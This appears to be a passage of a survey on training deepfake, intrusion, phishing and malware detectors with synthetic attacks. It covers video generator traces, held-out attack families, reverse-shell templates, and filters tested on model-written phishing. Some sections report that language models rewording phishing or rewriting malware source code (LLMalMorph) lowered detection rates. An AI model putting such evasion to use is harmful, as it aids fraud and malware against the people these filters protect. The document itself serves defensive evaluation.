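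In the speech test, the difference between the two distances was a much better guide than either distance alone. This may be why Baidya and colleagues found no useful pattern among text generators. They measured only how far each model's answers were from those of ChatGPT, which supplied their training fakes, but text from a new model can be close to ChatGPT's and even closer to human writing.

Some generators were much harder to detect than others. In the video test, AUROC ranged from 0.63 on a model listed as Wan to 1.00 on Open-Sora itself. It was 0.66 on Pika and 0.70 on Luma, but over 0.999 on SEINE and Pyramid-Flow, two models that had supplied no training clips. The speech classifier was trained on a 2019 collection and tested on 84 English speech generators. It caught every clip from several of them but only 39.2% from DeepGram, 48.2% from Kyutai and 52.0% from Microsoft's VibeVoice.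 The test included no genuine recordings from the new collection, so it measured missed fakes but not false alarms.

A generator with a large positive margin adds little to a test, because its fakes resemble those the detector was trained on. This may explain some very good results on unseen generators. In *Mind the Rift* (2026), a video detector trained on six generators and tested on a seventh caught 97.9% of the seventh's clips on average, and never less than 94.9%. But the seven include ModelScope and VideoCrafter2, from an older family whose clips last about two seconds at most. Leotta and colleagues left that family out of their collection in favour of newer designs.

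The audit came out before DF26, so it does not show whether HunyuanVideo's clips lie near Veo's and far from Kling's. The margin does suggest an explanation for DFD-FCG's 0.205 on Grok. In the toy example, any detector that had learned to associate high numbers with fakes would rate clips from a generator centred on −3 as more genuine than the genuine clips.

Pagon and colleagues warn against treating the margin as a cause. It is computed from the same representations that the classifier uses, and it reduces each generator to an average and a spread. It also requires clips from the new generator, and a defender who has those can run the detector on them directly. The margin is more useful for deciding what to train on next, since a few clips from a new generator are enough to estimate roughly which available generator is closest to it.

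### A trace that many video models share

One physical reason for such closeness is that many video models share a component. Like latent diffusion models for images, most video generators work on a compressed version of the clip and then use a decoder to expand it. The clip is usually compressed in time as well, so most of these decoders rebuild the first frame alone and the following frames in groups of four. Quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group.

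*VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this grouping without the original generator. The method compresses and rebuilds a clip with the decoder of an open model, Wan 2.1, and records how far the result differs from the original. It repeats this from 24 starting points, each one frame later than the last. The error is lowest when the decoder's groups line up with the groups in the clip, so for a generated video it rises and falls every four frames. A camera records each frame separately, and genuine clips showed no such pattern. Re-encoding genuine clips with an ordinary video codec did not create the pattern, but passing them through a decoder did.

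The pattern was significantly stronger than in genuine clips for 30 of the 36 generator versions that could be compared, including commercial ones. It repeats every eight frames in LTX and Kling 3.0, and about every five in Wan 2.6, as one would expect if Wan 2.6 makes video at 24 frames per second and the service delivers it at 30.

These lengths partly match the retraining results. HunyuanVideo has the common four-frame pattern, and the detector trained on it did badly on Kling and on LTX's image-to-video clips. But it did just as badly on Wan 2.2's image-to-video clips, which also have the four-frame pattern, and the detector trained on LTX did not improve on Kling. GenD-PE also scores frames one at a time, so it cannot detect a pattern across frames and could at most learn the marks a decoder leaves within each frame.

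A score based only on the rhythm, with no training, had an AUROC of 0.762 on DF26, better than all 15 detectors trained on Open-Sora clips for comparison. When the researchers looked specifically for an eight-frame pattern, the AUROC reached 0.872 on Kling 3.0. Kling's clips therefore contain evidence of their origin, and the retrained detectors failed on them because of mismatch.

The rhythm is too weak to use as an alarm alone. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, it catches 34% of clips from the median generator. It fades in clips with little movement and in downscaled clips, which are common on social networks. On Veo 3.1 it reached only 0.734 even at full resolution.

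Decoders can also be used to make training data. Sun and colleagues passed genuine videos through several open decoders and labelled the rebuilt copies as fakes. They resized and compressed each original and its copy identically, so a detector could not learn from differences in file format or subject. A detector trained only on these pairs, with no clips from a video generator, had an AUROC of 0.909 on the open models in AIGVDBench and 0.919 on the commercial ones. A defender may therefore get much of the benefit of sharing an attacker's generator by sharing only its decoder.

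### Clips that defenders may not train on

Shykula and colleagues had 198 clips from Kling but could not retrain their detector on them. They had bought the commercial clips through Higgsfield, a platform that sells access to many video models, and its terms of use forbid training on them. Anyone who obtains DF26 may test a detector on the commercial clips but may not use them to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model. Measuring which open model is closest to Kling in order to choose training data might also count as a prohibited improvement.

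To comply with the platform's restrictions, the researchers did not use commercial models to generate the podium clips. DF26 therefore does not test how well detectors recognise a commercial model's imitation of an official statement, which is arguably the most dangerous of the three scenes.

These rules mainly restrict defenders, because fraudsters can ignore them. A fraudster is already committing a crime, so breaking a platform's terms adds little risk beyond a closed account. They can then use the clips to deceive a bank or train any model. The bank has a legal department and a reputation to protect, so it has to ask permission or do without the clips.

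Researchers have other reasons to avoid commercial models. Leotta and colleagues left them out because their visible watermarks would give the fakes away, their content filters block many requests involving people, and outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Defenders therefore often train on open models and hope that the detector transfers to commercial ones. HunyuanVideo's results on Grok and Veo show that it sometimes does, and the decoder method may make transfer more likely without using any commercial clips. The bank would still have no right to train on the Kling fakes that it can buy from the platform.

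### When nobody knows the generator

Defenders can also collect fakes already in circulation, whichever model made them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with media that people flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social networks or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. A team of seven decided what was fake by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. In a check of a tenth of the videos, reviewers disagreed about 6.6%, but only 2.1% were disagreements over whether the video was real or fake.

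Three published video detectors did much worse on clips from the eight generators than on their original test data. GenConViT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.63, StyleFlow's from 0.95 to 0.51, and FTCN's from 0.87 to 0.50. FTCN's design was almost perfect when Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on clips from the same generators.

The researchers then trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT rose to 0.82, FTCN to 0.71 and StyleFlow only to 0.56. The gain was clearest on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. GenConViT and FTCN had been on average 21.3 percentage points less accurate on these videos than on others, and the training cut that gap to 5.4 points. The detectors had lacked suitable training examples, and those examples did not need to be labelled with the generator that made them.

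More examples did not help with every fake. The detectors relied on a fake video being fake throughout and on the face being the part that had changed. Even after further training, they were about 35 points less accurate on videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body, and about 17 points less accurate where only some of the faces were fake. A detector trained on DF26 would probably share this weakness, because every fake in DF26 is entirely generated.

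The best of six commercial video detectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 78%, well short of the 90% accuracy that Chandra and colleagues take as the minimum for a trained analyst. The retrained GenConViT had a higher AUROC but an accuracy of 75%, and it had the advantage of learning from the same collection. The researchers conclude that the vendors' lead over free detectors probably comes mostly from their training data. A bank cannot use the results to choose a product because the researchers' contracts with the vendors required them to keep the detectors anonymous.

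Commercial detectors had improved in 2026 tests, but they varied widely. The detector that Miyachi and Uys sell did slightly better on the 2024 videos than the best of the six, but it still missed most fakes at a strict threshold. *VendorBench-100* compared five named products on 100 deliberately difficult still images, including frames from Veo and OpenAI's Sora. The products' AUROC ranged from 0.702 to 0.979. At their usual thresholds, they caught between 25% (Sightengine) and 99% (Neural Defend) of the fakes.

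TruthScan had an AUROC of 0.923, but its threshold was so strict that it caught only 35% of the fakes and flagged none of the genuine images. Neural Defend caught nearly all the fakes but wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images. That sample is too small to tell whether its false-positive rate would be far too high for a bank or whether the three errors were bad luck.

Detectors also performed poorly on real political deepfakes in *Fit for Purpose?*, where no academic or government detector reached an AUROC of 0.75. Paid products were better at ranking fakes above genuine material, but many classified a large share of the fakes as genuine until an expert adjusted the threshold. Most detectors did noticeably worse on video than on images.

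## Intrusion detectors trained on synthetic attack traffic

A video detector looks for traces that a generator leaves in a clip, but a network intrusion usually has no such traces because it consists of ordinary connections made with ordinary software. Defenders can still use a generator to make synthetic attack samples from recordings of past attacks for training an intrusion detector. Attackers and defenders seldom run the same model in this setting, so the hard case for an intrusion detector is a type of attack the defender has never recorded, whereas for a video detector it is a clip from an unseen generator.

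### Flows, features and attack families

Computers send data over a network in small packets. Intrusion detection software usually groups the packets of one connection between two machines into a flow and describes the flow with numbers called features, such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction, the average packet size and the gaps between packets. The detector scores these features and never reads the contents of the packets.

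CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection, contains five days of such traffic. Its attacks are grouped into families, and those within a family work in similar ways. In a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, one machine sends a server so much traffic that it can't serve anyone else, and a distributed attack (DDoS) does this from many machines. A port scan tries a machine's numbered connection points to find which services it runs. Brute-force attacks guess passwords, botnet traffic passes between hijacked computers and whoever controls them, and web attacks exploit flaws in websites.

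The attack families differ widely in size. For *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed duplicates from a corrected version of the collection, which left 171,634 DoS flows but only 104 from web attacks and 11 from Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software.

Recordings from real break-ins are even harder to get, and *PHANTOM* (Al-Karaki, Khan and Al Athamneh, 2025) explains why. Companies rarely disclose detailed logs after an attack because they worry about regulators and their reputation. The records they do share often lack reliable labels, since analysts can't always tell what kind of attack they saw. To collect enough examples of the rarest attacks, researchers would have to monitor thousands of networks for years, and they cannot ethically attack a working network to make more.

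### Training on generated flows

A traffic generator treats a collection of flows as a table, with a row for each flow and a column for each feature. It learns which values occur together, for example that port scans tend to be short and contain few packets, and then produces new rows. The defender trains a detector on these rows, either alone or combined with the real ones.

The usual check is to train on synthetic flows and test on real ones. Vela and Pellicer (2026) did this in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They had criminal investigations in mind, where the rules of evidence may forbid training on the original recordings. Their detector was XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They measured it with the F1 score,

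F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of attacks caught and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for normal traffic. On real flows from CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 after training on synthetic flows and 0.97 after training on real ones.

The generator had also learned from CIC-IDS2017, and the test attacks came from the same network and belonged to the families it had copied. The result therefore shows only that the generator reproduced one dataset well enough to replace it. Similarly, testing a detector on output from the same generator used in its training shows only how well it handles more of the same kind of data.

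When Vela and Pellicer repeated the test on two other collections, training on synthetic flows lowered macro-F1 from 0.98 to 0.52 on UNSW-NB15 and from 0.96 to 0.24 on Kitsune. The Kitsune detector caught every attack, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 94% of normal flows, as calculated from the reported figures. Vela and Pellicer attribute the drops to too few features (CIC-IDS2017 had 78, UNSW-NB15 had 45 and Kitsune had 7) and suggest a minimum of about 30. Three collections are too few to establish a minimum, and UNSW-NB15 failed with 45 features. The paper also describes its generator inconsistently, as CTGAN, a GAN for tables, in one place and as a simpler statistical model in another.

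Al-Karaki and colleagues report an F1 of 0.979 for a detector trained only on flows from their generator, PHANTOM, which combines a GAN with another kind of generative network. The test flows they call real also came from a program, which produced 100,000 flows in five classes and gave each class its own statistical pattern. A detector trained directly on this program's output scored 1.000, so the classes must have been easy to separate.

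The detector trained on PHANTOM's flows also missed all 200 examples of the rarest attack, in which an ordinary user tries to gain administrator rights. These examples made up 1% of the test set, so missing them all barely affected the overall score. But defenders need synthetic samples most for rare attacks.

Generated flows have helped most when the defender already had a fair number of real examples of an attack. *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection*, by Sánchez-Carballo, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez (2026), trains a separate diffusion model on each type of attack and uses the output to fill half the gap in size between the large and small classes of traffic. On real test flows, this raised the F1 for the two smallest attack classes from 0.73 to 0.84 with the neural network TabNet, and from 0.82 to 0.88 with XGBoost. Filling the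 whole gap brought no further benefit and made TabNet much worse.

Even the smallest class had 20,000 real training flows, so the experiment provides little evidence about a defender who has only 50. Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues also say that their results do not show whether the detectors would work on unseen networks or unseen kinds of attack.

Cross-generator tests, which are common for images and text, seem to be missing from this field. Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) could have run one. For *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification*, they fitted eleven generators to a merged collection of about 170,000 flows with 43 types of attack, and judged the generators by how closely their output matched the real flows. The three best scored above 98% for statistical similarity, and a classifier trained to tell their flows from real ones reached an AUROC of only about 0.64. A cross-generator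 test would be less informative here than it is for images, though, because eleven generators fitted to the same recordings all imitate the same attacks.

### Moving to another network

Training on real traffic doesn't guarantee good detection on traffic from other sources either. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. When training and test flows came from the same collection, its accuracy was 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT, a collection from internet-connected devices. Training on one collection and testing on the other gave accuracy below 40% in both directions.

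Other researchers have found the same. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier test in which four nearly perfect classifiers fell to chance level on other versions of the dataset they were trained on. In another test, detectors for industrial devices lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 when the dataset changed.

These are cases of domain shift. A new dataset has different normal traffic, different attacks and sometimes a different way of computing the features, so testers have to keep the network the same to find out how a detector performs on a new attack.

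### Altered attacks and held-out families

Zaro trained intrusion detectors on synthetic attack traffic. The original plan was to alter known attacks and use them as stand-ins for "zero-day" attacks, which the defender has never seen. The plan also included testing on whole families of attacks held out of training, to check that the stand-ins behaved like new attacks. They did not, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

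The experiment compared four detectors on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data: two based on decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a small 1D convolutional network and FT-Transformer, a transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of normal flows, and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random samples.

The experiment altered attacks by perturbation and mixing, neither of which uses a generative model, so it is only indirect evidence about generated traffic. Perturbation changes some of a flow's features to make it look less suspicious. Zaro allowed changes to the 42 of 82 features that an attacker can influence, such as the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, and left the victim's replies unchanged. One search program went through these features in random order, pushed each up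 or down, and kept any change that lowered the detector's score. In the main comparison, it could at most roughly double a typical feature's value.

Mixing blends two flows from different families,

new flow = λ · (flow from family A) + (1 − λ) · (flow from family B),

with λ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7.

For the held-out test, Zaro removed one family, retrained the detectors on the other five and measured how much of the missing family they caught. The table gives the percentage of attack flows caught, averaged over the five runs. For perturbed attacks, it uses the results from whichever search evaded each detector best.

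| Test attacks | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Known families, perturbed | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Mixtures of two known families | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 70.6 |
| Held out: DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Held out: DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Held out: port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
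| Held out: brute force | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Held out: botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Held out: web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of held-out families | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

Every detector caught at least nine in ten perturbed attacks, but the neural networks caught only about a quarter of the flows from families they had not seen. For the tree-based detectors, a better search for evasive changes would not have closed the gap between perturbed attacks and unseen families. Zaro solved the search problem exactly for a sample of flows and found that, for at least 99.8% of them, no change within the same limits could evade detection.

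All four detectors caught every DDoS flow, probably because the training data still included DoS attacks, which also flood a server. Without DDoS, their averages drop to 71%, 28%, 11% and 7%. A detector that flagged flows at random would catch 1%, and the neural networks did little better than that on brute-force attacks.

The perturbed attacks also don't help a security team choose between detectors. The random forest and XGBoost both scored 99.7% on them, but the random forest caught almost twice as much of the unseen attack families.

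Results for the same family also varied widely between runs. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. A company's chance of noticing a new attack could therefore depend on which flows were in the training sample. The botnet and web-attack figures are the least certain because each run had only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows to test.

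Zaro repeated the experiment on a separate dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three detectors and three runs. On average, the random forest caught 83.3% of unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. All three caught at least 96% of perturbed attacks. The tree-based detectors did much better than on the earlier dataset. XGBoost caught every unseen brute-force flow, compared with 4.2% in the earlier one, so a family's name is a poor guide to how hard it will be to detect. XGBoost still missed most port scans and web attacks.

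Splitting the flows by time instead of at random made little difference to the gap. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family in CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the rest, detection of perturbed attacks was still 29 to 62 points higher than detection of unseen families. The false-positive rate on the later normal traffic rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

### High AUROC, few detections

XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, but it caught about 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

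Both figures are correct. An AUROC of 0.949 means that an average port scan scored higher than about 95% of normal flows. The test contained 40,000 normal flows, so about 2,000 of them scored higher than an average port scan, but the threshold allowed only about 400 false alarms. Most port scans therefore scored higher than nearly all normal traffic but too low to raise an alarm.

AUROC can also hide a large difference between detectors. Averaged over the held-out families, it was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, but the random forest caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks and XGBoost caught 40.2%. The two detectors differ in how they rank the most suspicious few per cent of flows, and that part of the ranking contributes little to AUROC.

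The same problem affects detectors that train only on normal traffic and flag whatever looks unusual, even though they seem well suited to new attacks because they need no attack examples. Zaro tried two. An isolation forest, which looks for flows that are easy to separate from the rest, had an average AUROC of 0.88 and caught 10.5% of attacks. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal flows and flags those it rebuilds badly, had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 4.6%. Normal traffic contains plenty of strange but harmless flows, such as unusually large backups, so limiting false alarms to 1% requires a threshold that most attacks don't reach.

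### Why generators produce variants of known attacks

A generator of attack traffic learns to match its examples. Training a GAN adjusts the generator so that a second network, the discriminator, classifies its flows as recorded traffic. If the generator produced a flow typical of an attack missing from the recordings, training would push the discriminator to reject it. A generator trained on password guessing will therefore produce more password guessing, with different durations and packet counts. Its training does not lead it to produce port scans, which consist of many brief connections to different ports.

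Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader version of this argument in 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*. They wrote that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to its examples, but finding new attacks means recognising activity that resembles none of them. They also stressed that normal network traffic varies widely and that mistakes have serious consequences. Zaro's results for the two detectors trained on normal traffic fit their argument. Adding examples from a generative model trained on known attacks doesn't change the task, because the new examples resemble the old ones.

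Only one study directly tests a generative model against a held-out attack family. In *A Novel Solution for Zero-Day Attack Detection in IDS*, Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026) used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset. They removed all remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, from the training data of both the generators and the detectors. They then fitted four GANs to the remaining traffic and added 30,000 synthetic flows from the two rarest remaining attack families to the detectors' training data.

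At a 5% false-positive rate, five detectors caught an average of 10.2% of the missing attack family when trained without generated flows and 19.5% when trained with flows from the best GAN. The generated flows helped, but the detectors still missed about four in five of these attacks, at a false-positive rate five times what Zaro allowed. More than half of the gain came from one detector, a support vector machine, which went from 0% to 28.5%. A decision tree stayed near zero, and one of the neural networks got slightly worse.

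The GANs that imitated real traffic least faithfully helped most. In a separate check with all five classes of traffic, Mu and colleagues measured the typical distance from a generated flow to the nearest real one, which ranged from 0.15 for the most faithful GAN to 8.2 for the least. Average detection of the missing family rose with this distance, from 11.4% to 19.5%. This may be chance, since there were only four generators and results differed widely between runs. But it fits results with images, where steering a generator away from its usual output helped detectors on unseen generators far more than adding ordinary images did. If the pattern holds, close resemblance to recorded attacks, which researchers usually use to rank traffic generators, is a poor goal for a defender worried about new attacks.

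### Synthetic shell commands

Some defenders rely on human knowledge of attacks instead of a trained generator, as in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024). "Living off the land" means misusing programs already on a computer, so the intruder need not install anything suspicious. A reverse shell makes the hijacked machine connect out to the attacker, who can then control it. At least 30 ordinary Linux programs can open one, each in many ways.

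Security specialists wrote templates for the attack commands, with blanks for details such as the network address, port and file names. A program filled in the blanks, partly with values from the company's own everyday commands, and produced about as many attack commands as normal ones. The normal commands came from a network of about 50,000 Linux machines. The researchers used 70% of the templates for training and the other 30% for testing.

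The same type of detector, a set of boosted decision trees, was trained on three versions of the attack data. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it caught 99.94% of the test attacks after training on the full set of variations, but 7.12% after training on a single default version of each template. Repeating those default commands until they were as common as the normal ones raised this only to 7.75%, so the benefit came from variety and not from the number of examples.

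The false-positive rate had to be so low because the network records about 12 million events a day. If the detector scored each of them, a rate of 0.001% would mean 120 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% would mean 120,000. But the test had only about 235,000 normal commands, so the threshold depended on the two or three that scored highest, and a new sample of commands could shift it noticeably.

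The 99.94% is also easier to reach than Zaro's held-out figures. The test attacks were synthetic too, and all were reverse shells, so no type of attack was new. Several templates are nearly identical, including pairs that differ only in whether they call `python` or `python3`, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Trizna and colleagues say that other living-off-the-land techniques need further testing.

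The detector had also learned a shortcut: it relied most on the full stops in network addresses as a sign of an attack. When the researchers rewrote the attack commands throughout in equivalent forms, for example by giving the address as one long number without full stops, the detector caught nothing. Adding altered commands to the training data largely restored detection. The failure therefore came from a mismatch between the training data and the altered commands, which specialists could correct because they knew other ways to write the same attack.

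More training data can't help if the evidence never reaches the detector. When an intruder uses one common form of reverse shell, some logging software records only that somebody started an interactive shell and omits the connection to the attacker. An administrator who opens a shell for routine work can leave the same record. The remedy for this overlap is to log more of what happens on the machine.

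## Phishing and malware filters trained on model-written attacks

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or paying a false invoice. Malware is software that steals data, spies on its victim or damages a computer. Both are attacks whether a person or a language model wrote them. Phishing filters and antivirus programs don't need to know who wrote an item, because they can look for what it is meant to do.

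### Looking for intent

Machine writing is a poor sign of phishing because honest companies use the same models. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing by language models, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Suppose models help write 80% of phishing emails and 40% of genuine ones. A perfect detector of machine writing would then catch 80% of the phishing but wrongly flag 40% of the genuine mail.

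An attack's purpose is a better target for filters because the attacker can't remove it. A phishing email has to get its reader to do something, and malware has to act on the computer. Defenders also have plenty of real examples to learn from, since researchers were already collecting phishing emails about 17 years before ChatGPT appeared.

An honest email and a fraudulent one announcing that a supplier has changed its bank account can be word for word the same, so the recipient has to check the sender's address or phone the supplier.

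A company that sells access to a model can look for malicious intent earlier, in the customer's request. Three of the 18 defences in the survey work at this stage. They do not protect against a fraudster who runs an open model on their own computer.

### Ten filters and six generators

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing filters as their makers released them. Five came from academic papers. The other five, which they call industrial, include the open-source spam filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd but not the filters inside Gmail or Outlook.

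They scored each filter with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, FP the number of genuine emails wrongly flagged and TN the number correctly passed. A perfect filter scores 1 and a guessing one scores about 0. A filter that catches 80 of 100 phishing emails and wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine ones scores about 0.70.

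Nine of the ten filters did worse on model-written collections than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on model-written mail. Chen and colleagues warn that this comparison does not isolate the effect of machine writing, because the collections also differ in other ways.

In a more informative, controlled test, the researchers kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the generator. The table shows the MCC of five filters. Ministral is a small model from the French company Mistral.

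| Generator | SecureNet | ScamLLM | PhishingV3 | T5-Phishing | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.23 |

The choice of generator mattered a lot for some filters and little for others. SecureNet did more than three times as well on Llama's messages as on Claude's, while PhishingV3 did about equally well on every generator except DeepSeek. The academic filters date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot have been trained on messages from GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues do not say which of the other generators, if any, produced training samples for the filters.

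SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing emails, while XGBoost, a filter that classifies emails by writing style, caught 87.8%, yet their MCC scores were almost the same. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, which fits the reported figures, SecureNet flagged almost no genuine emails and XGBoost flagged about 70% of them. XGBoost therefore caught DeepSeek's phishing mainly because it flagged most emails, whether phishing or genuine.

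Rspamd scored exactly 0 on GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, most likely because it classified every message the same way. In normal use it can also check where a message came from, but this test gave the filters little more than text.

### What the missed messages lack

PhishingV3 missed some messages that SecureNet caught, so those messages contained usable evidence that PhishingV3 was not suited to detect. Chen and colleagues compared them with messages that both filters caught, excluding those written by DeepSeek. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages, depending on which model wrote them. Requests to log in or submit information were also less common, but a conversational tone was about equally common in both groups.

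The filter seems to have learned the stock phrases of phishing. A model can write the same request in milder words, and some models write more direct requests than others. Direct instructions to visit a page appeared in 37% of GPT's phishing and 84% of Gemini's.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of rewording 1,600 phishing messages. ScamLLM's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.57 when a model mainly swapped words for synonyms and 0.01 when it rewrote the messages freely. Between the same two methods, SecureNet's MCC fell from 0.74 to 0.46, but SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The aim of the messages had not changed, so these filters were reacting to wording.

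Persuasive language is also an unreliable sign of malicious intent. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than genuine messages on every combination of persuasion techniques that the researchers reported, such as an appeal to authority with a claim of scarcity. Most of this difference disappeared in model-written mail because models also make genuine messages more persuasive, so a reminder about a staff survey may use much the same techniques as a fraud.

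### Training on model-written phishing

A defender can try to correct these mismatches with synthetic attack samples. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, used commercial services, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, to generate 41,333 phishing emails, partly by rewriting real ones. After removing near-duplicates, they trained and tested filters on sets of about 13,700 phishing and harmless emails. The table gives the percentage of emails classified correctly by a tiny network (17,000 parameters), a small one (4.5 million) trained to reproduce a larger model's classifications, and ModernBERT (149 million), a recent relative of BERT.

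| Training emails | Test emails | Tiny network | Small network | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 87.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Real | Generated | 80.7 | 89.6 | 87.3 |
| Generated | Generated | 88.9 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
| Generated | Real | 71.9 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Both | Both | 92.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |

The generated training and test emails came from the same pool. ModernBERT was about 10 points more accurate on generated mail when it trained on generated mail instead of real mail. This gain estimates how much a defender benefits from sharing the attacker's generator. The test did not measure accuracy on attacks from a model outside the pool.

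Most of the gain came from wrongly flagging fewer harmless emails. The small network, trained only on real mail, already caught 98.3% of the generated phishing. But it wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless emails in the generated collection (calculated from the reported figures), against about 2% in the real collection. The paper lists model-written harmless emails as part of the generated data, and a filter trained only on real mail may have treated their style as a sign of phishing.

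Filters trained only on generated mail missed much of the real phishing when they were too simple. The tiny network caught 45% of it. The small network caught 98% but raised many false alarms.

Training on both real and generated mail gave the best overall results, but a bank would probably get worse ones. Some generated emails are rewrites of real ones, so a random split can put an email in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set. Most of the real harmless mail available to researchers also comes from one company, Enron, and is more than 20 years old.

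T5-Phishing, one of the ten filters in the survey, shows that a filter can do well on familiar emails and badly on others. Its makers designed it to detect model-written phishing during a study at a large organisation, where it recognised 98.96% of such emails, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it did worse than guessing on three of the six generators. Both the generator and the type of email had changed, so either could be the cause.

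Some filters do well without any model-written training samples. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and genuine Enron emails, then tested them on 88 phishing emails, 43 written by GPT-4o and 45 by Llama 3. The training emails are older than language models of this kind, so the classifiers' training data and the test attacks did not share a generator.

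The classifiers caught between 46.6% and 100% of the 88 emails. The best one represented words as numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The worst result came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose detection rate fell from 93% to 47% when the researchers added a step that corrects spelling and splits joined words.

This test is too small and selective to show much about real use. All 88 emails were phishing, so it gives no false-positive rate. The researchers picked the emails by hand from about 300, keeping those that looked most convincing. On a larger set of real mail, with phishing from 2015 to 2024, the best F1 score was 84.4%, compared with 99.5% on phishing from the training period. Old training data was therefore a problem even without model-written attacks.

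A filter can also look for intent more directly. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a method by Nahmias and colleagues that asks several language models questions about persuasion in each email, then classifies the email by their answers. After training only on traditional phishing and genuine mail, it reached an F1 score of 91% on a set that included 333 model-written phishing emails, each aimed at a particular person. The method is expensive to run, and the persuasion scores in the survey suggest it could struggle with genuine mail that a model has polished.

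### Malware rewritten or written by models

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by its signature, a pattern in the program file that matches a known threat. A language model can change the file while trying to keep its function, much as it rewords a phishing email. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this with an open model and the source code of ten Windows malware programs. The researchers made 618 variants and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines.

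Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases (73%). For one simple program, the share of engines that flagged it fell from 72% to 41% on average. For several complex programs the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for some others it hardly changed. On average, 72% of the engines still flagged the variants of Dexter, one of the complex programs.

Many variants no longer worked as malware. Among the variants that fewer engines recognised, the share that still worked ranged from 20% for one program to 86% for another. A drop in detection therefore overstates the danger, because it includes broken variants, which are harmless.

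The researchers also tested three machine-learning detectors, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two missed all ten original programs and the third caught four, so the strict threshold was a bigger problem for these detectors than the rewriting.

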